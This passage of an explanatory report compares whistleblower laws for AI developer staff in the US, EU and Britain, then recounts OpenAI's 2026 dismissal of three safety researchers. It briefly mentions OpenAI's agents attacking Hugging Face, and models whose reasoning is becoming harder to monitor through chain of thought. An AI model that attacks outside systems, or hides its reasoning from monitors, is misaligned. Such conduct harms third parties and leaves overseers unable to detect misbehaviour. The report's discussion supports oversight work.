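An earlier analysis by the California Legislature describes protection for "employees and contractors of large developers who report risks or noncompliance". *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility for protection and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. The amendments also cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, but these fines are for breaking the safety rules, not for retaliating against staff. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the bill, could not recall key details of the changes when Winshell asked him.

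The word "illusion" is too strong, because a risk assessor can now report a lawful but catastrophic danger, which section 1102.5 did not allow, and can ask a court for a quick order if dismissed. The criticism is much fairer for other employees. The first person to notice a danger may be an engineer with no formal responsibility for safety. An engineer who has read headlines about the new whistleblower law but not its definition of a covered employee may take a risk because they mistakenly believe it protects them.

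One argument for a narrow law is that a broader one might have failed, since Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a wider AI safety bill, SB 1047, a year earlier. SB 53 passed the Senate 29 to 8 and the Assembly 45 to 7, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*, but those votes do not show that legislators had to exclude contractors and most engineers to pass it. Fisher Phillips says critics had attacked SB 1047 for its heavy-handed mandates on developers. Letting more people contact the Attorney General would add little to those mandates.

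Another argument for a narrow law is that it lets fewer people take confidential information outside the company with legal protection. The Legislature did treat employees' reports as sensitive, exempting them from the state's public records law because they might contain information that could threaten public safety. The Attorney General must also strongly consider trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security before passing a report to other officials.

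However, these safeguards would protect a secret equally well if an infrastructure engineer had reported it, because the short list of recipients is what keeps information away from competitors and the press. Excluding most staff adds little protection for secrets and reduces the number of warnings the state receives. Employees outside the safety team may be more likely to misunderstand what they have seen, but the requirement of reasonable cause already screens out the weakest reports.

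### The first year

It is too early to tell how well the whistleblower section works. Employees' reports are exempt from the public records law, so nobody outside the government can request and count them. The Attorney General must publish an annual report on them from 1 January 2027, using anonymised and combined information.

Even then, the figures will be hard to interpret. A low number could mean that developers are careful, that employees are afraid to report, or that few people qualify for the law's protections. The Attorney General's report won't count complaints made only through a company's internal channel. If only two or three people have come forward, the report may have to be very vague to protect their identities.

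The state's subpoena to OpenAI in the autumn of 2026 concerned incidents that were already public, so it is not evidence that the section works either.

The most detailed assessment of SB 53 so far is *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), released in November 2026 by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research institute. Singer, Bateman and colleagues call the Act "a critical first step" that should not be the last. They explain that it relies on companies to design their own safety practices and publish the evidence for them, while giving government bodies the power to check the companies' claims. They think California still needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models and make sure the state receives enough information about serious incidents.

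Employees can tell officials what a company's quarterly summary leaves out. But the current law gives contractors who know about an omission little reason to risk reporting it.

Singer and colleagues have unusually extensive practical experience, but they are not entirely detached from the subject. One member of the writing group now works for California's Office of Emergency Services, another works for Anthropic, and a member of the advisory group has joined OpenAI.

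### New York, Connecticut and Illinois

Three other states have since passed laws on frontier developers, and two of those laws include whistleblower sections modelled on California's. Congress could still override all three laws.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Connecticut, SB 5 | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower section in force | January 2026 | None | October 2026 | January 2027 |
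| Who can report a catastrophic danger | Covered employees | No provision | Covered employees | Covered employees |
| Government recipients named | Attorney General and federal authorities | No provision | None | Attorney General, state emergency agency and federal authorities |
| Anonymous channel at large developers | Yes, with monthly updates | No provision | By January 2027, with "reasonable" updates | Yes, with monthly updates |
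| Enforcement of the section | Employees can sue | No provision | Attorney General can seek up to $1,000 per violation and court orders | No private right to sue under the Act itself |

New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). It takes effect on 1 January 2027. The codified text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026), has sections on transparency, incident reports and penalties but none on whistleblowers.

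New York's strong general whistleblower statute, Labor Law Section 740, makes this omission less serious. The New York State Department of Labor's *Notice of Employee Rights, Protections, and Obligations Under Labor Law Section 740* shows that the statute covers former employees and independent contractors. It protects reports to a supervisor or public body about a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, and sets no minimum number of deaths. The contractor and the infrastructure engineer could therefore be better protected in New York than in California, even though New York's AI law doesn't mention them. They would still lack an AI-specific anonymous channel and a yearly reminder of their rights.

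The Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026) leaves a model's escape from control out of its definition of catastrophic risk. A warning about an escape therefore counts as a warning about catastrophic risk only if the model might go on to launch a cyberattack, commit a serious crime or help someone make a weapon. Most catastrophic escapes would probably involve one of these.

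The drafting of Connecticut's version causes a bigger problem. California's law includes managers and colleagues with authority to investigate among the people who may receive a report. Connecticut's version instead lists them as the people whom a company's policies may not allow to retaliate, and its danger provision names no recipient. That provision also forbids only policies and contracts that permit retaliation, so a company that punished an employee without such a policy might claim it had not broken the rule. A separate clause protects any employee whose report falls under the state's general whistleblower statute.

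A penalty of up to $1,000 will not deter a company that is willing to dismiss an employee with millions of dollars in unvested shares. The Attorney General's power to seek a court order matters more, because the order could require the company to change what it does.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* copies most of California's section, including its definition of a covered employee and its danger standard. It closes one of California's gaps by adding the state's emergency agency to the list of recipients. But it leaves out California's rules on the burden of proof, legal fees and temporary court orders, and says it creates no private right to sue.

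Employees in Illinois will probably rely more on the state's general Whistleblower Act, which already protects those who tell a supervisor, board member or government agency in good faith about a substantial and specific danger. The danger need not be catastrophic, and the employee need not work in safety. The state's attorney general can also sue employers who violate the act, according to the National Law Review (2025).

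The AI law adds a clause to that Act that forbids employers to retaliate against any employee who, in good faith, discloses a violation of the AI law. Unlike most of the clauses before it, this one doesn't specify who must receive the disclosure. A researcher in Illinois who told an outside evaluator about a violation could argue that the clause protects them, although a court might decide that legislators did not intend to protect disclosures to private parties. The clause will also have limited use at first, because large developers don't have to publish and follow a safety framework in Illinois until January 2028.

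## European Union and British protections

European and British law sometimes protects an AI developer's employee who takes a warning to the press, while few of the American laws described so far would. This protection matters most to staff in European offices, including Google DeepMind's headquarters in London.

The AI Act sets rules for developers that offer AI in the EU. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019), usually called the Whistleblower Directive, protects people who learn of a breach of EU law through their work and report it. Article 87 of the AI Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87*, applies the Directive to reports of AI Act infringements and to the people who make them.

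### When protection began

Employees gained this protection on 2 August 2026, about three weeks after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, had amended the AI Act days earlier. It postponed several deadlines but did not change Article 87. The amended timetable in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* still gives 2 August 2026 as the Act's general starting date.

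The omnibus reduces what employees can report for now. It delayed the main duties for high-risk AI systems until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system, and companies can't breach those duties before they apply. Duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, but developers of models already on the market at that point have until August 2027 to comply. A fault that breaches these duties in a newer model might therefore not yet be a breach in an older one.

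### The AI Office's reporting tool

The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, opened an online tool for whistleblowers on 24 November 2025, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission encourages whistleblowers to report potential abuses of AI systems* (2025). eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* reports the Commission's warning that the Whistleblower Directive would not automatically cover reports about the AI Act until August 2026. Until then, users had to rely mainly on confidentiality. AIWI's Karl Koch argued that existing rules on reporting unsafe products might already protect some of them, according to Digital Watch's *EU unveils AI whistleblower tool*.

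The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* is open to people with a professional connection to a provider that the AI Office supervises. They can write in any EU language, attach documents and stay anonymous. A secure inbox lets officials ask follow-up questions without learning who the person is, which is useful because a first report often leaves out something an investigator needs. People without a professional connection have to use the Commission's separate *AI Act Complaints Tool*, which requires a name and contact details.

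The AI Office aims to acknowledge a report within seven working days and to decide within fourteen whether the matter falls within its powers. It then gives feedback within three months, or six in exceptional cases.

The facts in a report can identify its sender, even if the report was encrypted. If only four people saw a test result, an employer who learns that the AI Office has it may guess who sent it. The Directive therefore requires officials to protect the whistleblower's name and any other detail that could reveal their identity. It also protects anonymous whistleblowers from retaliation if their employer identifies them.

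The Commission's page on the tool doesn't give the number of reports received. Each year, member states must send the Commission any statistics they have on reports to national authorities, but this duty doesn't cover reports made directly to the AI Office.

### Internal, external and public reports

The Directive requires companies with at least 50 workers to have an internal reporting channel. An impartial person or department must follow up on reports, and the company must acknowledge each one within seven days and give feedback within three months of the acknowledgement. OpenAI's policy sets no deadline for reviewing a safety concern, so the Directive gives European staff a firmer timeline when the concern involves a breach of covered law.

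Member states must encourage people to report internally first if the company can deal with the breach and the person sees no risk of retaliation. Employees may still go straight to the authorities, or report to both at once.

The Directive protects someone who goes public in three situations:

- They have already reported to an authority, with or without reporting internally first, and nobody took appropriate action within the deadline.
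- They have reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may be an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, for example because the damage could be irreversible.
- They have reasonable grounds to believe that reporting to an authority would risk retaliation or would probably achieve little, for example because someone might destroy the evidence.

An ignored internal report alone therefore does not protect an employee who goes public. In an online guide to the Directive, Koivula and Koch describe the first condition more loosely, as a report made "internally or externally" that left the problem unaddressed. An employee who relied on that summary and went public without first reporting to the authorities could lose protection. Koivula and Koch also note that countries have implemented the right to go public differently, often as a last resort.

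The Directive defines public disclosure as making information available in the public domain. A private conversation with an independent safety organisation may not meet that definition, and it isn't a report to the employer or an authority either. A researcher might therefore have better protection for publishing a warning than for privately asking an outside expert whether it was correct.

### Proof, contracts and outside evaluators

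Under California's SB 53 or the proposed federal Act, an employee who loses their job after reporting a breach must first show that the report contributed to the dismissal. Under the Directive, they need to prove only that they made a protected report and suffered harm. The court must then presume that the harm was retaliation, and the employer must prove that it had "duly justified grounds". This may be easier for employers than meeting the American texts' standard of "clear and convincing evidence", which the Directive doesn't require.

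The Directive forbids many forms of retaliation, including causing financial loss, damaging someone's reputation on social media, and blacklisting them across an industry. Shutting a critic out of a share sale would probably count as causing financial loss. The Directive calls for full compensation but leaves the details to national law, so countries could treat lost shares differently.

No contract, company policy or arbitration agreement can waive these rights. People are not liable for breaking a confidentiality agreement or disclosing a trade secret if they had reasonable grounds to believe that the disclosure was necessary to reveal a breach. OpenAI's old exit agreement could not have stopped a former employee in Paris from reporting a breach that the Directive covers, though it might still have restricted other criticism. Member states must also penalise anyone who hinders reporting,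 which S. 1792 would not do.

The Directive also closes a gap that worries supporters of S. 1792. An evaluator's employee can report breaches at another organisation they deal with through work. The Directive also protects the whistleblower's employer, and it forbids retaliation such as cancelling a contract. If one of an evaluator's staff reported a developer to the AI Office and the developer ended the evaluation contract as a result, both the employee and the evaluation organisation could have a claim.

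### Limits of the Directive

The Directive protects only reports of breaches of covered law, whereas the American danger standard can protect a warning about lawful conduct. But the Directive defines a breach broadly, including conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule. People may also report a breach that is very likely but hasn't happened yet, and they are protected even if they are wrong, provided they had reasonable grounds.

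The AI Act makes many dangers reportable because Article 55 requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks. Koivula and Koch give the example of an employee who reports that such a model has inadequate cybersecurity. Someone who finds that a model helps people make a dangerous virus could similarly argue that the developer has failed to reduce a systemic risk.

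Protection is most uncertain for employees who report risks from internal models. The Emerging Technology Observatory's copy of the AI Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, unless the testing takes place in real-world conditions. Koivula and Koch think it is unclear whether the Directive covers risks arising only from internal use. If it doesn't, protection would be weakest where outsiders have the least chance of discovering a problem. An employee might still be able to rely on another law within the Directive's scope, such as network security rules.

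Protection may also vary by country, because a directive instructs member states to pass their own laws, and employees normally sue their employer under those laws. Every member state had passed one by July 2025, but a 2024 Commission report had found shortcomings, including in the range of breaches covered and the protection against retaliation. Koivula and Koch also warned that some countries might be slow to extend their laws to breaches of the AI Act. When they wrote their guide, Ireland had not named an authority to receive disclosures about AI. Employees can avoid that problem by reporting to the AI Office, since the Directive protects people who report to EU bodies in the same way as those who report to national authorities. They would still need to go to a national court to challenge a dismissal.

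The Directive has no clause on staff outside the EU. In Koivula and Koch's view, it protects employees only if EU law governs their working relationship. This would cover an employee in Paris with an American contract and an employee in California with an EU contract, whatever their citizenship. By this test, most staff at OpenAI's and Anthropic's American offices would not qualify. They could still send a tip to the AI Office, but the Office could do little for them if their employer found out.

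### Britain's 1998 Act

Britain left the EU before the deadline for implementing the Directive, and relies on the Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998, which added whistleblower protections to the Employment Rights Act 1996. These protections cover employees, most agency staff and some contractors, but generally not volunteers or consultants who run their own businesses.

The original Act lists six kinds of problem that workers may report:

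- a crime
- a breach of a legal obligation
- a miscarriage of justice
- a danger to the health or safety of any individual
- damage to the environment
- deliberate concealment of any of these

The fourth category makes the Act useful to AI researchers because it covers a danger even if it breaks no law and threatens only one person. The problem may also be outside Britain, so a researcher in London can report a danger at an American office. The worker must reasonably believe that the information tends to show one of these problems and that disclosing it is in the public interest.

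A disclosure that only states an opinion may not be protected. In *Kilraine v London Borough of Wandsworth* (2018), the Court of Appeal held that a disclosure must contain enough specific facts to be capable of showing one of the listed problems. "The model gave working instructions in eight of ten tests, and the release is on Friday" would probably meet that test, but "this company is reckless" probably would not.

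Workers can get protection most easily by telling their employer. A worker may also tell a "prescribed person", meaning a regulator or other recipient on an official list, but must then reasonably believe that the information is substantially true and falls within that recipient's remit. The list includes the Information Commissioner for data protection, the Health and Safety Executive for dangers arising from work, and Members of Parliament. None of these recipients specialises in frontier models. The AI Security Institute, the government body that tests such models, does not appear to be on the list, so workers may find it harder to get protection for warning the officials best able to understand their concerns.

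Workers may go to anyone else, including a journalist or an independent evaluator, if they meet stricter tests. They must reasonably believe that the information is substantially true, must not act for personal gain, and must behave reasonably in all the circumstances. One of three further conditions must also apply:

- They reasonably expect their employer to punish them for reporting to it or to a prescribed person.
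- There is no relevant prescribed person, and they reasonably expect the employer to hide or destroy the evidence.
- They have already told the employer or a prescribed person substantially the same thing.

To decide whether an outside disclosure was reasonable, a tribunal considers whom the worker told, how serious the problem was, whether it was continuing, and how the employer responded to any earlier report. If the problem was exceptionally serious, the worker doesn't have to meet any of the three further conditions, but the disclosure must still have been reasonable.

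The Act voids any agreement to the extent that it would prevent a protected disclosure. This covers both employment contracts and settlements of legal disputes. As in the EU, the rest of the agreement remains in force.

British employees find it harder to prove retaliation than EU employees do. If a company dismisses an employee, the tribunal asks whether the disclosure was the main reason, and recent recruits generally have to prove that it was. Compensation has no upper limit, and the employee can ask for a temporary order within seven days of dismissal. But the Act does not require AI developers to set up a reporting channel or require anyone to investigate what a worker reports.

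Britain's Employment Rights Act 2025 added sexual harassment to the list of reportable problems from April 2026, but nothing specific to AI. Campaigners have long wanted an independent Office of the Whistleblower, but several bills to create one had failed by the time the Act passed.

### A researcher who goes public

Courts don't seem to have published a judgment about a frontier model under either law, so any application to AI has to rest on the laws' wording. Suppose tests suggest that a new model would help an amateur make a dangerous virus. A researcher reports this to the company, which doesn't respond for three months. The researcher then publishes a summary of the results and leaves out anything that would help someone make the virus.

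| Change in the facts | Researcher in an EU country | Researcher in London |
|---|---|---|
| The release is next week | Probably protected, because the danger is imminent | Probably protected |
| The release is a year away | Probably not, unless telling an authority would be risky or useless | Possibly, but a tribunal may ask why the researcher didn't try a regulator |
| An authority also took no appropriate action by its deadline | Protected | Stronger case than after an internal report alone |
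| The company will use the model only internally | Unclear | Possibly, if the model still endangers someone |
| The danger breaks no law | Not protected | Possibly protected |
| A newspaper paid for the story | The Directive has no rule against payment | Probably not protected |

The researcher in the EU could improve their position by reporting to the AI Office and the company at the same time. If they report to both on 1 March and nobody acts, they can normally go public in early June. If they contact the AI Office only in June, they may have to wait until September. An extension could add three months in either case. In London, the ignored internal report already satisfies one of the three further conditions, so the dispute would probably be about whether publication was reasonable. A detailed reply from the company explaining why its experts disagreed would weaken the researcher's case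 more than silence would.

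## OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in 2026

On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. OpenAI says they mishandled sensitive information. The researchers say this was a pretext, and that the company punished them for speaking up about safety or for working with outsiders. One of those outsiders had helped with an investigation that OpenAI had agreed to.

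### Six days inside OpenAI

After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, the company let METR and Redwood Research examine its internal records. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that the team of three at first had only two days on site. OpenAI invited them back twice, which brought the total to six days. Two worked for METR, and the third was Ryan Greenblatt, then Redwood's chief scientist, whom METR contracted to help read the agents' logs.

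The three had far more material than they could read in six days, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. They warned in their report that these agents had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". A knowledgeable employee is very useful under such conditions because they can say in a few minutes which records matter and what is missing from them.

Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for the investigation. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal article, describes disagreement inside the company over how much METR should see. OpenAI said that Mia Glaese, its vice-president of research and safety, wanted to keep the company's intellectual property from outside groups. Korbak says he argued internally that METR would get too little access. OpenAI allowed only a limited inquiry,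 but the report published in late August still revealed the scale of the attack.

Evaluators can therefore bring employees' knowledge to the public in a form that is easier to trust. The employee suggests where to look, and the evaluators check the records and publish their own findings. This works only if the employee can talk to them without fear.

### The leak about Astra

Many recent AI models write out their reasoning before they answer. Researchers call this text the chain of thought, and by reading it they can sometimes notice that a model is planning to misbehave. OpenAI staff used chains of thought to investigate the Hugging Face attack. In 2025, before they joined OpenAI, Balesni and Korbak led a paper arguing that developers should preserve the ability to monitor models this way. Wang was a co-author, as were leaders from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta.

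Developers could lose this ability if they built models that did more of their reasoning internally. In the summer of 2026 Greenblatt drafted a proposal for companies to avoid such designs, and Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI Slack channel that included the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. By August Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal. He says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive, and that OpenAI authorised him to speak to Greenblatt about it. He then gave Greenblatt a version without company secrets.

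On 1 September The Information reported that OpenAI's newest model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but its thinking less visible. Pachocki called the reporting "confused", but also worried about starting a race to build models that nobody could monitor. That worry is a safety reason to keep a design secret, since competitors who hear that it works may copy it. But outsiders who know nothing about the design can't judge how urgently the industry needs an agreement against it.

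### From the phone inspections to the open letter

Within weeks an OpenAI official told staff that the company was investigating the leak. In September its security team called Balesni, Korbak and Wang, among others, into meetings and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and wanted to see their chats with him on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. The investigators found that some of the three had set their messages to disappear. A week later OpenAI summoned the three to simultaneous meetings and dismissed them.

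Greenblatt denies leaking confidential information to The Information. The three researchers also deny being the publication's source, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. They wrote that they had worked with outsiders "in coordination and discussion with board members and the C-suite".

The researchers published their letter on 8 October. They had addressed it to OpenAI's board members and safety committees, and it contained three main requests:

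- OpenAI should keep its promise to embed outside safety auditors, and not use the dismissals as an excuse to withdraw from it.
- It should preserve people's ability to monitor frontier models.
- It should continue to support open discussion between its safety researchers and those elsewhere.

They also asked for clear rules on working with outside safety organisations, "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are". Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, calls these requests modest and says OpenAI would have expressed support for them whether or not it meant it.

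In a staff memo of 7 October, the day before the letter became public, an OpenAI research leader wrote that the company "strongly" agreed with the recommendations. On 9 October OpenAI said publicly that its investigation had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter". It also said that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns and would remain "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes.

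### What each side says

Neither side disputes that OpenAI dismissed all three after an internal investigation, or that Korbak dealt with METR on the company's behalf. The two sides disagree about whether the three broke the rules and, if so, whether that was the real reason OpenAI dismissed them. The table gives the researchers' accounts of what OpenAI told them.

| Researcher | Reason OpenAI gave, by the researcher's account | The researcher's answer |
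|---|---|---|
| Balesni | He talked too much to outside safety organisations, which he took to imply that he had leaked intellectual property | He never shared any, and he believes that OpenAI dismissed the three for putting safety above its near-term interests |
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and he believes the real reason was his warnings about losing the ability to monitor agents |
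| Wang | She repeatedly accessed an executive's email | She had asked OpenAI to remove her access nearly a year earlier, opened one sensitive email by mistake, reported it at once and showed it to nobody |

In a post on 8 October, Korbak said that OpenAI had given him no details of what he had done wrong and had put nothing in writing. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026) reproduces the post. In their letter, the researchers also wrote that Balesni had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

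OpenAI has responded to some of these points. It says it had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. It also says it had no problem with Wang's access to the inbox itself, which leaves unclear what it thinks she did wrong. In KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, the company claims that the three broke its policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group.

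OpenAI has not said publicly what information the researchers mishandled, who received it or what the further breach was. Nolan cites a Bloomberg report that some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. The source of The Information's article is also unknown.

The disappearing messages make the dispute harder to settle, because once they are gone, neither OpenAI nor the researchers can show whether the researchers sent a secret. Korbak calls such messages "basic security best practice" in Silicon Valley, and they do protect a conversation if somebody later steals a phone.

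The researchers' earlier public posts give some support to OpenAI's claim that it tolerates dissent. While still at the company, Korbak wrote that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" and very happy to be allowed to say so. Balesni put the chance that AI kills all humans above 10 per cent. OpenAI might have acted sooner if it punished people simply for alarming opinions. The posts are weaker evidence of how OpenAI viewed close contact with outside investigators.

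### Congress, California and the new evaluators

Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, responded to the first report by saying that OpenAI appeared to be "firing whistleblowers". According to Common Dreams, he promised to send the company a demand for transparency, but it is unclear whether he did. A letter to Sam Altman written before the dismissals, published by Casar's office, complains that OpenAI had not released the logs of the Hugging Face attack and calls for congressional hearings.

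None of the three researchers appears to have announced a legal claim by early December, although they could have complained privately to a government agency. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November over its agents' attacks, not the dismissals. He alleges that the company created a public nuisance and broke the state's unfair competition law, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). He also says OpenAI answered his subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages. No court has tested these allegations, and OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office.

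OpenAI kept working with METR, though the researchers had feared it would use their dismissal as an excuse to stop. On the day California sued, OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other evaluators, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. It promised them access to models, source code and "discussions with the researchers and engineers responsible for the work", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

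Korbak wrote that Altman's September promise of "employee-like access" had turned out to be "just an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to abandon quietly. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) includes his criticism and details of how the evaluators may talk to staff.

OpenAI approves in advance which employees may talk to Apollo. If anyone else contacts Apollo, it must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. Sydney Von Arx of Nightingale, one of the researchers who discovered the German wiki incident, says that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack. But Korbak and Greenblatt had used that Slack to communicate during the August investigation. OpenAI replies that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, and that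 it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

An employee on the approved list has an advantage over Korbak because the company has approved the conversation in advance. An employee who isn't on the list can't raise a problem with Apollo without the company finding out, so the arrangement is poorly suited to the warnings that executives least want to hear. Apollo did secure the right to explain the limits of its work publicly, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right an essential part of the agreement.

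### The line between permitted and forbidden sharing

Whether a conversation is authorised can depend on its subject and the app used, even when the same two people are talking. Greenblatt wrote an outside proposal about AI design, then became a contractor with access to OpenAI's logs, and was later suspected of receiving a leak. OpenAI had authorised Balesni to discuss the proposal with him and had assigned Korbak to the investigation Greenblatt worked on. Neither the authorisation nor the assignment necessarily covered discussing Astra's design or using Signal. A researcher who talks every week to someone in Greenblatt's position could break the rules by accident, or could use the permitted conversations to hide a forbidden one.

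Anthropic limits what employees can share according to subject. In the autumn it agreed to give METR staff "employee-like access" to its offices, tools and systems, and told employees to share information with them except in certain categories. One of these is model architectures, which Anthropic considers especially likely to leak. This rule is easier for employees to follow, but it would exclude the kind of information at issue in the Astra leak. An employee could tell METR that a model's written reasoning had become less informative, but probably not which design change had caused this.

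Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI thinks the law probably shouldn't protect disclosures to private safety organisations, but he added that this did not make the dismissals right. He withheld judgement on them until more facts came out. One argument against protecting such disclosures is that private evaluators don't answer to voters and may later work for a competitor. If the law protected disclosures to all private evaluators, employees could choose any of them and a company would have little control over its secrets.

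Critics of the dismissals point to the lack of oversight. Shaunna Thomas, who runs the political action committee Guardrails Alliance, said that insiders are "a crucial factor in keeping the rest of us safe" while there are no clear regulations. Officials may also be unable to judge a technical warning. A narrow law could partly address both concerns by protecting only disclosures to government-approved evaluators who have accepted a legal duty of confidentiality.

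Korbak says that OpenAI had told him to talk to METR, so his defence doesn't depend on whistleblower law. If so, the question is whether he stayed within his instructions. But at-will employment lets a company dismiss someone for honestly misunderstanding their instructions, or for conduct it had previously allowed. A successful legal claim would therefore probably have to rest on safety concerns the researchers raised inside OpenAI, for which California law offers some protection.

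### Two earlier dismissals

OpenAI had dismissed safety staff in disputed circumstances before. In April 2024 it fired the researchers Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on its superalignment team, and Pavel Izmailov for allegedly leaking information. Silicon UK's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* says it was unclear at the time what they had leaked.

Aschenbrenner gave his own account two months later. He had written a memo arguing that OpenAI was not doing enough to protect its model weights and technical secrets from foreign spies, and he shared it with the board after a major security incident. According to Mowshowitz in *OpenAI #8*, he says that human resources gave him an official warning for sharing it. OpenAI's main official reason for later dismissing him was that he had shared a brainstorming document with outside researchers six months earlier. But he says someone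 told him he would have got only a warning if he had not written the security memo, a remark that *OpenAI #8* treats as a sign of retaliation. OpenAI has denied that his security concerns led to his departure.

In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, a safety executive who had opposed its plan to allow sexual content in ChatGPT and had raised concerns about child safety. Landymore reports in *OpenAI Fires Top Safety Exec Who Opposed ChatGPT’s “Adult Mode”* that OpenAI dismissed her after a leave of absence, and that she denies its claim that she discriminated against a male employee.

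| | Aschenbrenner, 2024 | Beiermeister, January 2026 | Balesni, Korbak and Wang, autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concern raised | Weak protection against spies | Sexual content and child safety | Models that are harder to monitor, and the pace of development |
| OpenAI's stated reason | Leaking information | Sex discrimination | Mishandling sensitive information |
| Main public evidence of retaliation | The remark he says he heard | Dismissal within weeks of her objection | Their recent safety work, and the lack of written reasons |
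| Evidence that could test it | A record of the exit conversation | The discrimination inquiry's files | The leak inquiry's files, and the treatment of others it questioned |

### Why motive is hard to prove

A pretext is a stated reason for a dismissal that hides the real one. The stated reason can be true, since an employee may have broken a rule that the company would have overlooked if a less troublesome person had broken it.

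Suppose 40 of 100 researchers discuss work on an unapproved messaging app. The company inspects the phones of only the ten who talk to outside safety groups, finds that four have used the app, and dismisses them. The other 36 who broke the rule keep their jobs. An outsider might suspect the company of punishing people for their outside contacts, but if it was looking for a leak to one of those groups, it had a legitimate reason to start with those ten. Nobody has reported how many of the other employees OpenAI questioned had used Signal, or what happened to them.

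The timing of a dismissal is also weaker evidence when the employee works on safety. A researcher whose job is to identify dangers may raise a concern every month, so a dismissal for any reason would come within a month of one. Timing is stronger evidence in Beiermeister's case because she had opposed one particular launch. But a manager who had discriminated against a colleague could also have opposed a launch.

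California's SB 53 makes retaliation somewhat easier to prove, because covered employees need only show that their report contributed to the dismissal, not that the stated reason was false. If Aschenbrenner could have proved that the remark about his memo was made, it would have been strong evidence under such a test. But SB 53 did not exist in 2024, and a memo about poor security does not necessarily report a breach of law, so he may have had no legal claim even with good evidence of a motive.

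The researchers dismissed in 2026 worked in California's AI industry after SB 53 took effect, and the law may well have covered people in their jobs. But they have not described a comparable remark linking their dismissal to an internal safety report. They would also have to show that their concerns met the law's demanding standard. Even a correct warning that future designs might be hard to monitor could be too general to establish a specific danger of catastrophe.

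When a company explains little about a dismissal, its former employees have less to disprove. Mowshowitz suggests that Aschenbrenner's case may have influenced how OpenAI handled the 2026 dismissals, because the explicit reason Aschenbrenner says he was given made the company look worse. There are also innocent reasons for silence. OpenAI says it generally keeps employment matters private, and describing a leaked design in detail would spread the secret further.

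### What colleagues conclude

OpenAI's remaining staff have to judge their own risk without seeing the investigation's files. They know that three colleagues who worked closely with outsiders lost their jobs and that the company would not say exactly why. Sayidali and colleagues similarly argue, in Beiermeister's case, that the near impossibility of proving retaliation "is its own message" to everyone still at the company.

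Korbak said that former colleagues had told him they were now afraid to raise safety concerns or talk to third parties. He is a party to the dispute, and nobody has published a survey of OpenAI's staff that could confirm his account. Current employees had made no public comment when Mowshowitz wrote about the dismissals. They may have been afraid, thought OpenAI was right, or not known enough to judge.

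Even a small increase in employees' fear could make a report much less likely. In the earlier example, 100 people each had a 2 per cent chance of reporting a problem, and the chance of at least one report was about 87 per cent. If the dismissals cut each person's chance to 0.5 per cent, the chance of at least one report would fall to 39 per cent. The fall would be the same even if OpenAI had good reason to dismiss the three researchers, because employees respond to the risk they think they face.

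Clear rules would reduce some of this fear, since employees could tell which apps, recipients and subjects were safe. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes a protocol for employees' discussions with the new evaluators, which partly meets the researchers' request. But employees can't learn from rules written in November whether OpenAI applied its earlier ones fairly. An independent arbitrator could read the investigation's files in confidence and publish a judgement on whether the breaches were serious and whether others had committed them without losing their jobs. If OpenAI acted fairly, it would benefit too, because employees would have better evidence than the company's word.

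## Resignations and open letters by staff in 2026

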